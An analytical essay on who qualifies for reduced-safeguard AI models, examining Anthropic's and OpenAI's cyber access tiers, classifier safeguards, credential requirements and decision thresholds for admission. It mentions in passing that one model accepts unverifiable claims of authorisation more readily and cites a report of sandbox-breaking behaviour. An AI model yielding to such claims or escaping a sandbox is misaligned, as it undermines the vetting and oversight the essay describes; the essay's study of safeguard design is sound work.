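# Who qualifies for AI models with fewer safeguards, and whose values the admission rules express

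## What lifting safeguards means and where values enter an admission rule

Companies that develop large AI models add safeguards to refuse, block or limit help with dangerous tasks. They can train a model to decline certain requests, and they can add an automated filter that stops conversations the model would have continued. Both measures also hinder people who have good reasons to ask. An engineer checking whether an attacker could reach a hospital's patient records needs much the same help as the attacker. A biologist who designs viral shells to carry gene therapies uses techniques that could also help make a weapon. Such knowledge is called dual-use because it can be used for protection or research as well as to cause harm.

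Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now give approved users versions of their strongest models with fewer safeguards, mainly for work in cybersecurity and biology. Permission to use such a version is reduced-safeguard access, and a scheme for granting it is a trusted-access programme. Each programme needs an admission rule, meaning the criteria, evidence and procedure that determine who gets in. The rule depends on estimates of risk and on judgments about which work deserves help, which mistakes are worse, and who gets priority when places are limited. Evidence about an applicant can't settle those judgments, so someone has to make them.

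### One model, two levels of safeguard

In November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released two products that show how the arrangement works. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users, while organisations must apply for direct access to Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. They differ in the systems around the model's weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that turn input text into output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes their weights as identical.

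Much of that machinery consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced the design in June 2026. If the classifiers find nothing in a user's request, Fable answers it. If they detect a request in a covered field, such as one to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user learns of the switch. In version 5.2, Opus 4.8 takes over blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 takes over blocked biology requests, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. For an approved Mythos user, Anthropic relaxes the safeguards in the field that the approval covers, so the same request can reach the full model. The two products perform almost alike on tasks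 that seldom set off the classifiers. On one test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

The developer of a version like Mythos has usually lifted only some of the safeguards, although people sometimes call such a version "safeguard-free". Anthropic's June plan for biologists removed the safeguards on biology and chemistry and kept those on cybersecurity. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, and by default Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as relaxing "certain" safeguards in one passage of the system card and as having none in another, but only the first description fits the refusal results. Anthropic does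 have a variant without any safeguards, which it calls "helpful-only", but it comes from the training process and approved customers do not receive it. Besides removing filters, a developer can lift safeguards by training a separate model not to refuse in a given field.

Not every Mythos user goes through vetting, the check on an applicant's identity, affiliation, purpose and security. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme for cybersecurity. Anthropic instead limits what they can do with the model through that product.

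Approval for a version with fewer safeguards is worth more when the general version blocks more, and Anthropic has chosen that level of blocking deliberately. In June it wrote that it had prioritized an early release over narrow safeguards, so the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1 it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and it accepted that the filter would continue to block some benign work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, including roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they are, most of the blocks eliminated were presumably on harmless requests, though the drop in blocks alone doesn't prove this.

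### The six parts of an admission rule

Debates about releasing AI tend to conflate how capable a system may become with who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Toh and Jain (2026) separate these decisions in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but their scheme sorts different systems into tiers. The two-level design of Fable and Mythos isolates the question of access more cleanly because both have the same underlying capability and only the permission varies.

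A complete admission rule specifies six things. The first is *who* may have access, which could be a named person, a team or all of a company's employees. The second is *where*, and the user's country, the employer's country and the location of the protected systems may differ. The rule also specifies *what purpose* the user may use the model for and *what proof* the reviewer will accept. Finally, it specifies *who decides* and *how access can be revoked*, including the grounds, notice and chance of appeal.

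A hypothetical rule might let security staff at registered companies in any country use the model to test systems that their employer owns, if they provide a company email address and a professional certificate. The developer's staff decide who gets access and may withdraw it at any time. Changing "systems that their employer owns" to "systems whose owner has agreed" would admit outside consultants. Dropping the certificate requirement would also admit self-taught staff. Adding a list of permitted countries would exclude applicants who still meet every other condition.

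The other parts of an admission rule depend on proof. A credential is a certificate, affiliation, registration or track record that a reviewer accepts as evidence that an applicant can be trusted. Every credential is a checkable proxy for what nobody can observe, above all intent. The conversation with the model is a poor place to collect such evidence, since anyone can type that they have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, which is a reason to check credentials before access begins.

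Toh and Jain describe three ways to assign AI systems to tiers, which also apply fairly well to applicants. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Legislators can set thresholds in statute, which have authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies against published criteria. For the most capable systems, they would tie access to legitimate need and organisational responsibility, with identity checks, logging and revocation. Much of that proposal depends on the phrase "legitimate need", and values enter a rule through phrases like this.

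### Words that describe and praise

Values enter an admission rule when someone weighs wrongful admissions against wrongful refusals, ranks qualified applicants for too few places, or applies a word that expresses approval as well as describing. Philosophers call such words thick concepts. Calling someone "courageous", for example, both describes how they act and commends them for it. Admission rules contain many of these words. Anthropic invites organisations that pursue "beneficial applications" to apply for Mythos, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to the same programmes if their "legitimate work" runs into the safeguards.

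Cybersecurity programmes rely on the word "defensive". Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weak points before a criminal does. The tester may use the same keystrokes as a criminal. The work is defensive because of the owner's consent and the tester's aim, together with a view about whose systems deserve defending. Two reviewers of a police plan to break into a criminal gang's servers could agree on every fact, including that the operation is lawful, and still disagree about whether to call it defensive.

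A drafter can try to remove the approval implied by "legitimate" by defining it as, for example, "lawful in the country where the applicant works". A reviewer can more or less check that, and two reviewers would usually reach the same answer. But the drafter has then chosen to defer to each country's legislature, including those that punish security researchers for reporting flaws and those that permit their agencies to attack foreign hospitals. Another drafter might choose professional custom as the standard, which would admit different people. Definitions help applicants by making a rule more predictable. They also move the value judgment from the individual case to the choice of definition, where people can at least read it and object.

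### How sure is sure enough

Even after the terms of an admission rule are settled, the reviewer must judge whether an applicant will misuse the model. Evidence will never make that certain, so the reviewer has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Philosophers of science have argued for seventy years about whether that decision involves a value judgment.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make value judgments to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, in the moral sense, a mistake would be. A scientist should demand a high degree of confirmation for the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but much less for the hypothesis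 that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that, for any given test, a stricter standard of evidence yields fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better test reduces both. In her example, animal studies of the pollutant dioxin, a false positive leads to excessive regulation, which burdens industry, and a false negative leads to lax regulation, which endangers public health. A vetting team with a fixed set of documents faces a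 similar trade-off. If it judges them more strictly, it will turn away more misusers but also more honest applicants.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that scientists must make value judgments if their job is to accept hypotheses, but he denied that this is their job. He imagined testing samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings, and finding the same probability that each whole batch is sound. One might pass the bearings and reject the vaccine, as Rudner would expect. But the vaccine could be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. A scientist who declares the batch acceptable once and for all cannot serve both the physician and the veterinarian. Jeffrey thought it better to give both of them the probability and let each decide using their own utilities, the numbers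 that express how good or bad each outcome would be.

Applied to admission, this suggests that a reviewer should estimate the chance that an applicant will misuse the model, say 0.5%, and someone else should decide whether that is too high.

Jeffrey's reply does not free whoever makes the decision from value judgments. His own criterion of rational choice multiplies utilities by probabilities. He argued against accepting hypotheses because one hypothesis has to serve many different choices, but an admission decision is a single choice about a definite act. He also allowed that a scientist might take on the further job of deciding case by case, which is what a developer does when it approves and refuses applicants. Where the same staff estimate the risk and rule on the application, they may weigh the possible errors without ever making that weighing explicit.

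It is harder to say whether the reply protects the reviewer. Rudner had anticipated it, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* accepts the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey responded that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the point one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas's objection seems more damaging for vetting because it concerns what happens before anyone arrives at a probability. She describes a set of rat-liver slides from a dioxin study published in 1978. Pathologists evaluated the same slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 evaluation, seven experts could not agree and settled the classification by majority vote. A pathologist will understate the danger by treating every borderline growth as harmless, or overstate it by treating every one as cancerous, and the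 figure that reaches the regulator already reflects that choice.

Evidence in an application file can also be borderline. Suppose an applicant once published working attack code after a software company had ignored her warnings for months. One reviewer counts this as part of her track record and another as a warning sign. The probabilities they report will differ, though neither has made an arithmetical mistake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A vetting reviewer is closer to Steele's adviser than to Jeffrey's laboratory scientist, since the reviewer's report exists only so that somebody can act on it.

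Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful because it lets an outsider dispute the weight a developer gives to harm without disputing the estimate of risk, or the reverse. Rudner would probably not have objected, since he thought objectivity consists at least partly in being precise about one's value judgments.

### A threshold for admission

Jeffrey's criterion allows such precision. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would misuse the model. Let *B* be the benefit a legitimate user produces with access, and *H* the harm a misuser does, both measured against what would happen if access were refused.

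| | Applicant is legitimate (probability 1 − *p*) | Applicant is a misuser (probability *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | +*B* | −*H* |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The criterion tells the decision-maker to multiply each entry by its probability, add along the row, and take the row with the larger sum. Refusing comes to zero. Admitting comes to (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, which is greater than zero when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *H*). So the decision-maker should admit when

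*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* = 1 and *H* = 99. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. If *H* is 999, it falls to 1/1000, or 0.1%. An applicant whose chance of misuse is 0.5% would be admitted at the lower estimate of harm, where admission has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495 = +0.5, and rejected at the higher one, where the expected value is 0.995 − 4.995 = −4. Two developers could therefore run the same checks, reach the same 0.5%, and make opposite decisions because one thinks the worst outcome is about ten times as bad as the other does.

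Since *B* and *H* are both comparisons with refusal, they change when the alternatives change. When Anthropic reduces Fable's false positives, a legitimate user gains less from moving to Mythos. If *B* drops from 1 to 0.4 while *H* stays at 99, the threshold drops to about 0.4%, and the applicant at 0.5% no longer qualifies, even though nothing about the applicant has changed. If misusers can get equivalent help from a model that anyone can download, *H* shrinks and the threshold rises. Monitoring also reduces *H* if it lets the developer catch and cut off misusers early, so the revocation part of a rule affects how strict the proof must be.

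The estimate of *p* is less certain than the formula makes it appear. If a programme has 200 approved users who act independently, and the developer would notice any abuse, the chance of seeing no misuse is about 37% when the true rate is 0.5% and about 82% when it is 0.1%. A clean record therefore favours the lower rate only mildly, yet with *H* at 999 the lower rate is at the threshold and the higher rate is five times it. Douglas makes the parallel point about a dioxin study, which used 50 rats at each dose and so could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals.

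Someone who concludes that no figure for *p* is defensible might turn to the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey also discusses. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst loss from admitting is *H*, and the worst from refusing is the forgone *B*. Whenever *H* is larger than *B*, a developer following minimax refuses everybody, however good their credentials. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy but reasonable on some occasions, and admitted that he had no account of which ones. A developer that keeps a capability from all outside users is in effect claiming that this is one of those occasions.

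### Ranking, fairness and who bears the harm

The formula applies to each applicant separately, but there are often too few places for everyone who passes. Anthropic, for example, planned to enrol "a small number of researchers" in its first biology programme, drawn from a variety of organisations across fundamental and translational research. When places are that scarce, some applicants who pass the threshold are still turned away, so the developer needs a principle for ranking those who qualify.

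Expected value is one such principle, though not everyone will like its results. With *H* still at 99, a large laboratory with a benefit of 3 and a 0.5% chance of misuse scores about 2.5, while a small one with a benefit of 1 and a 0.1% chance scores about 0.9, so the riskier applicant gets the place. A developer might instead favour those with the fewest alternatives, or draw lots among everyone who qualifies. Anthropic's mention of variety suggests another principle, spreading places across kinds of institution, which can mean passing over a stronger candidate from a kind already represented. Evidence about the applicants does not show which of these principles is correct.

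The formula also raises a problem of fairness. A reviewer who knows little about an applicant will judge them by their group, and the formula allows this. Suppose applicants from one country misuse the model at a rate of 0.5%, the reviewer has nothing else to go on, and the threshold is 0.1%. The formula then excludes all of them, although 199 out of 200 would have done no harm. Some people find this acceptable when the possible harm is enormous. Others hold that each applicant has a claim to be assessed on their own conduct, or at least to be given a reason and a chance to answer it, but no value of *B* or *H* can represent such a claim.

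The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. It subtracts *pH* from (1 − *p*)*B* as though both fell on the same person. Much of the benefit goes to the approved user, and some goes to the developer through fees, while the harm from a stolen exploit or an engineered virus would fall largely on people who neither applied for access nor were consulted. A developer could count all of their losses and still set *H* lower than they would, because it is deciding how much to risk other people's safety.

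## Anthropic's cyber programme: which institutions and credentials count

Anthropic gives outside security teams access to models with fewer safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. It opened the programme in mid-April 2026 with a single level of access and few members. In late May, AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, could name only three admitted companies. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing, which had supplied Mythos models to chosen organisations that secure critical software. The merged programme has three tiers. By then, the safeguards on Anthropic's general models blocked most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anyone who wants Claude's help with such work therefore has a strong reason to apply.

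### What each tier unlocks

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gave these terms in early December. The middle tier's name refers to red teams, which imitate attackers to find weaknesses in an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
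| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. That last ban will stop few serious attackers, because they have no reason to state their intent. Anthropic also blocks Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

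The limits of 75 and 25 apply to the team an organisation named in its application. Only members of that team may be added, and every administrator takes up a seat. If a customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. The cap reduces how many insiders could abuse the model and how many accounts a thief could steal. Defense Access is much looser, and on the Team plan it extends to every user in the company, whatever their job.

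To get Specialized Access, a company that runs a power grid must still show that it has authority to test such systems and describe the work it couldn't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators, so the tier depends more on the task than on the importance of the institution.

Anthropic compared the tiers using CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they intervened in 46, and the remaining four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they never intervened, and the model completed 34 of the 50, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts the success rate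 with no safeguards at 67.6%. On this test, nearly all the increase in successful attempts came between Defense Access and Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. Because the benchmark scores attacks, the low success rate under Defense Access shows that the safeguards work as Anthropic intended, but not how often they interrupt someone who is analysing malware.

### The proofs Anthropic accepts

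Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity or their business, describe their security work, accept the terms, and declare that they use basic protections such as two-factor authentication. They don't need a certificate. Individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports. Credentials matter much more for Red Team Access, where the proof Anthropic asks for depends on the applicant.

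A company's in-house team must supply evidence of a security programme, the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also offer one sign of competence, either members' certifications, public research or talks, or a redacted report of an internal test. A government team must supply all of this except the evidence of a security programme. Operators of critical infrastructure must also supply their listing in a sector registry.

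An established testing firm needs only one of four credentials in its own name: authority to assign numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws; a recent credit there for finding a flaw; full membership of FIRST, the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams; or an accreditation for testing firms. A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a client reference, statement of work or test report from the last 12 months.

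Anthropic lists these proofs without explaining which risk each one addresses. For each proof, the table gives a risk it probably addresses and people who would struggle to provide it.

| Proof | Risk it might track | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Security section of an annual report, ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type II audit, or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old | Weak controls that let staff or thieves abuse the access | Private firms without money for audits or bounties |
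| Named team, lead and headcount | Nobody answers for what the testers do | Companies where one generalist does the testing between other jobs |
| Advance approval of each test | Attacks without the owner's consent | Researchers whose messages to a system's owner go unanswered |
| Certifications such as OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester | Accidents by unskilled testers | Self-taught testers and people who can't afford the exams |
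| Published research or talks | Invented expertise | Testers whose contracts require secrecy |
| Authority to assign CVE numbers, or full FIRST membership | Careless handling of newly found flaws | Firms too new to have standing among their peers |
| Recent CVE credit | No record of reporting flaws | Firms whose clients keep the findings private |
| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP accreditation | Poor methods and lax supervision | Firms in markets where clients don't ask for them |
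| Registration at least a year old | Shell companies set up to obtain access | New firms |
| Recent client reference, statement of work or test report | Firms that exist only on paper | Firms still looking for a first client |

(ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report is an auditor's account of how well a company's controls worked over a period. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws.)

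Certifications are compulsory only for the smaller firms. An in-house or government team can offer a conference talk or a redacted report instead, and a firm with FIRST membership need not mention certificates at all. Reviewers have less to go on when a firm is little known, which is a reason for the stricter rule, but it leaves the fewest alternatives to the applicants with the fewest resources, who are least able to bear the burden.

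### Why a reviewer would rely on institutions

Victims and regulators can hold an organisation responsible. Anthropic collects the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and if it wants to use the model on behalf of customers, the name of a company officer who signs off. A firm that depends on clients' trust could lose a great deal if one employee commits a crime. It can also observe that employee at work for years, and so learn far more about them than a developer could from an application form.

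Organisations can also control their staff. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and logins that resist phishing. These controls protect against both insider misuse and theft. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how developers might favour defenders when they release AI with cyber capabilities, warns that approved defenders will become valuable targets for attackers. Even an honest researcher could be the easiest target if they work from an old laptop. The report places large software suppliers and security vendors in the top tier of its sample scheme partly because their stronger security makes credential theft less likely.

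Checking applicants also takes time. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't do. One review of an organisation can cover 75 people. Even so, Red Team reviews were running past their two-week target in early December because of high demand. Interviewing every tester would lengthen the wait, including for defenders with urgent work.

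Applicants attest to most of the staff controls themselves, which weakens the argument about those controls. Anthropic can enforce some through its own software, which keeps a workspace inactive until the login keys meet its requirements. But it generally has to trust a company's statement that it ran background checks, and a company that intends to misuse the model will say it ran them whether or not it did.

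### Wealth, age and employment

Critics could object that these proofs reward money, time and a conventional job as much as trustworthiness. Audits and paid bounties cost money. A registration rule requires a firm to have existed for a year, and a client reference requires it to have already had a client. A one-person company cannot supply two certified testers, which a company of fifty could easily do.

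Where applicants work also affects which credentials they are likely to hold. CHECK is a UK government scheme for firms that test public-sector systems, and FedRAMP assessors examine cloud services for the US government. A good testing firm in Nairobi with local clients has little reason to hold either, although it could seek CREST accreditation or FIRST membership, which are open to firms in many countries. Exam fees are also harder to afford for a self-taught tester in a poor country than for an employee whose company pays them. A CVE credit is probably the fairest of the accepted proofs in this respect, since anyone who finds and reports a flaw can earn one without paying for an exam.

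Requirements that take money and time to meet do not separate honest applicants from dishonest ones very well. An intelligence agency that wanted access through a front company could register one, wait a year, and pay for two people to sit exams. The same requirements might exclude an honest tester who has just left her job to start a firm. They are better at stopping opportunists, who would have to spend months preparing and leave a trail of documents. They are therefore more useful to a developer that fears many amateurs than to one that fears a few well-funded professionals.

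Admission can also help a firm gain admission again. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A firm with access can find flaws faster, and so collect the CVE credits and client references that help with its next application. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the security company already presents its approval as a credential, describing Anthropic's vetting as "an independent read on how we operate". Clients who take that at face value may prefer approved firms, though Anthropic approved those firms partly on paperwork they had because they were established.

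*Asymmetry by Design* anticipated this problem, warning that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and that the strictest schemes would shut out even skilled independent researchers and small start-ups. Many water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities are attractive targets with few resources for defence. Anthropic's Defense Access partly addresses this concern. The announcement, published in Spanish by NEX Panamá as *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, invites infrastructure operators of any size and mentions regional hospitals and municipal utilities.

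Anthropic also helps some defenders without giving them direct access to a less restricted model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and that a product that returns only a patch or an alert is much safer. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, the freely shared code that many other programs depend on. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free security scans and launched a separate programme that sends models and on-site engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may need a scan more than access to the model, but none of these measures helps an independent tester whose job is to write exploits.

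### What requiring a certificate would cost

Data could show whether people with certificates are more honest, but Anthropic gives no figures on how often certified and uncertified users misuse Claude. The OSCP exam, for example, requires candidates to break into practice machines and write up how they did it. Passing is good evidence of skill, but it is at best indirect evidence of good intent, in that a professional has a career to lose. Skilled people can also do more damage if they misuse the model, though they gain less from its help.

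Suppose the certificate does help predict misuse. Imagine 1,000 applicants, half of whom hold the certificate. One of the 500 holders would misuse the model, as would four of the 500 others. The rate of misuse is 0.2% among holders and 0.8% among the rest, a fourfold difference that most designers of screening tests would consider good. A developer that requires the certificate keeps out four misusers and 496 legitimate applicants, or 124 legitimate applicants for each misuser.

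Those figures don't show whether 124 is too many. If each legitimate user produces a benefit of 1 and each misuser does harm *H*, the net benefit is 995 − 5*H* from admitting everyone, 499 − *H* from requiring the certificate, and zero from refusing everyone.

| Harm from one misuser | Admit everyone | Require the certificate | Refuse everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +495 | +399 | 0 | Admit everyone |
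| 300 | −505 | +199 | 0 | Require the certificate |
| 600 | −2,005 | −101 | 0 | Refuse everyone |

The developer should drop the requirement if one misuser does less harm than 124 legitimate users do good, and should refuse even certificate holders if one misuser does more harm than 499 legitimate users do good. The threshold formula for a single applicant implies the same two values. The requirement makes sense only between them, so a developer that adopts it on these figures has taken a position, at least implicitly, on how bad misuse is.

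The example also assumes that all legitimate applicants provide equal benefit. If the 496 excluded people do work that nobody else does, such as securing software for charities, their average benefit might be 2 instead of 1. One misuser would then have to do as much harm as 248 ordinary users do good for the exclusions to be worthwhile. However, an organisation that fails to get Red Team Access can still receive Defense Access, so it loses only part of the benefit.

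Applicants will also respond to the rule. If two of the four uncertified misusers obtain the certificate, the requirement still excludes 496 legitimate applicants but only two misusers, so the ratio of legitimate applicants to misusers excluded doubles to 248. If 200 of the legitimate applicants obtain it instead and none of the misusers do, the ratio falls to 74. The second outcome is better for security, but those 200 people have to pay fees and study for months.

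The ratio also leaves out each applicant's claim to be judged on their own conduct. A developer can reply that it has no practical way to tell the 496 from the other four. That reply is stronger if the developer also accepts other evidence of the same quality, as Anthropic does for in-house teams.

### Individuals stop at Defense Access

Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, whatever evidence they provide. Anthropic lets them use Defense Access for bug bounty work and for reporting flaws to software makers, but reserves exploit development and offensive tools for organisations. This restriction is fairly new. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a single approval that lifted blocks on exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools, and AppSec Santa had said the programme was open to independent researchers. Members from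 that period keep their settings on older models, so the change affects newcomers and anyone who wants the same freedom with a newer model.

Anthropic's requirements for firms suggest that it doesn't exclude individuals for lack of skill. A testing firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent CVE credit in its own name, while a freelancer with fifty credits cannot apply. She could register a company, report her next flaw under its name, and apply as a firm, because the one-year minimum applies only to firms without such a credit. She would have to attest to a background check on herself, its only employee, and Anthropic might still refuse her, since meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. If Anthropic did admit her, it would have a registration number and a few promises about devices, but she would still have no colleague or manager to notice if she did something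 wrong.

A better defence of the exclusion is that most individuals lack the controls that most organisations have, and that Anthropic can't inspect thousands of home offices. *Asymmetry by Design* gives that view some support. It places security researchers in the middle of its sample tiers because their security is weaker and large numbers of people are difficult to vet. At that level, they may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real but may not get a detailed plan of attack on a chosen target. Yet *Asymmetry by Design* also proposes giving many "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed, expanded access to tasks such as exploit generation, with technical systems to manage and monitor their use. Anthropic already retains most members' data so that it can look for misuse. It could offer individuals a monitored version of Red Team Access with tighter limits, though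 this would require more reviewing and add some risk. OpenAI's cyber programme, by contrast, verifies individuals.

### Who can refuse or withdraw access

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. The government may have information about a front company that isn't in any registry, which is a sound reason to involve it when the model could help attack a power grid. But the guide for applicants doesn't name the agency or explain whether it advises Anthropic or can veto an application. A French grid operator that wants to test French systems has to accept a review involving a foreign government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used.

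The late-October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed factors that might lead Anthropic to turn an applicant down: the nature of the organisation's work, the laws where it operates, and the risks that someone would divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic also promised more caution towards organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By early December it had removed that list from the guide. It may still apply the same factors, in which case a firm with perfect certificates could be rejected for reasons the current guide doesn't mention.

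Refused applicants have also lost the appeal form that Anthropic provided in July, when it wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the December guide, they can instead apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps someone who forgot a document more than someone who sent the right documents and thinks the reviewer misjudged them.

Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October wording did not require a violation, so the newer text gives members slightly more protection. Anthropic decides whether a violation occurred, and the guide describes no notice period and no duty to show the evidence. Few people would want Anthropic to wait for a hearing while someone attacks a hospital, but the guide also describes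 no appeal after Anthropic withdraws access.

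## OpenAI's cyber programme: how individuals are verified, refused and removed

An independent researcher who can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access can apply in her own name to OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which launched in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI proposed checking users as well as requests, because a request alone often doesn't reveal its purpose. Individuals verified their identity through an automated check on a web page, and companies could request access for whole teams. OpenAI's goal, stated in its *Cyber Safety* guide for software developers, was that "very few users" would need to join.

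By April OpenAI planned a much larger programme, with thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added tiers, and the highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. Anthropic was then giving its comparable model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

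OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity offering, in May and added two access tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on general-purpose models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for penetration testing and writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

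In August OpenAI described both tiers, Blue and Red, as open to approved individuals. It now accepts individual applications only for Blue, though a few individuals hold Red as exceptions. Blue also no longer reduces refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These changes bring OpenAI close to Anthropic's position, which is to offer individuals help with defence and give the tools for attack to organisations.

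### What an individual has to prove

An applicant for Blue must be at least 18 and pay for an eligible plan. She must then turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and recovery by email or text message, and register a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy. OpenAI checks her plan and account security before she can start the identity check, which runs through the verification company Persona. The identity check includes a government ID, know-your-customer screening of the kind banks use, and other signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

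OpenAI moved the deadline for the security requirement twice. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) first set it at 1 June for individuals using the most permissive models. In August the company announced that all individual members would need hardware keys from 1 September, and it later gave existing members until 1 October.

The ID check links the account to a person the police could find, which should deter some misuse. The key protects the account after approval, because someone who steals the password still can't log in. Neither check shows whether the applicant is skilled or honest. But they cost little beyond a subscription and a key, so a self-taught tester without certificates or an employer can pass them. That makes OpenAI's route for individuals more open than Anthropic's rules for testing firms, at least at the lower tier.

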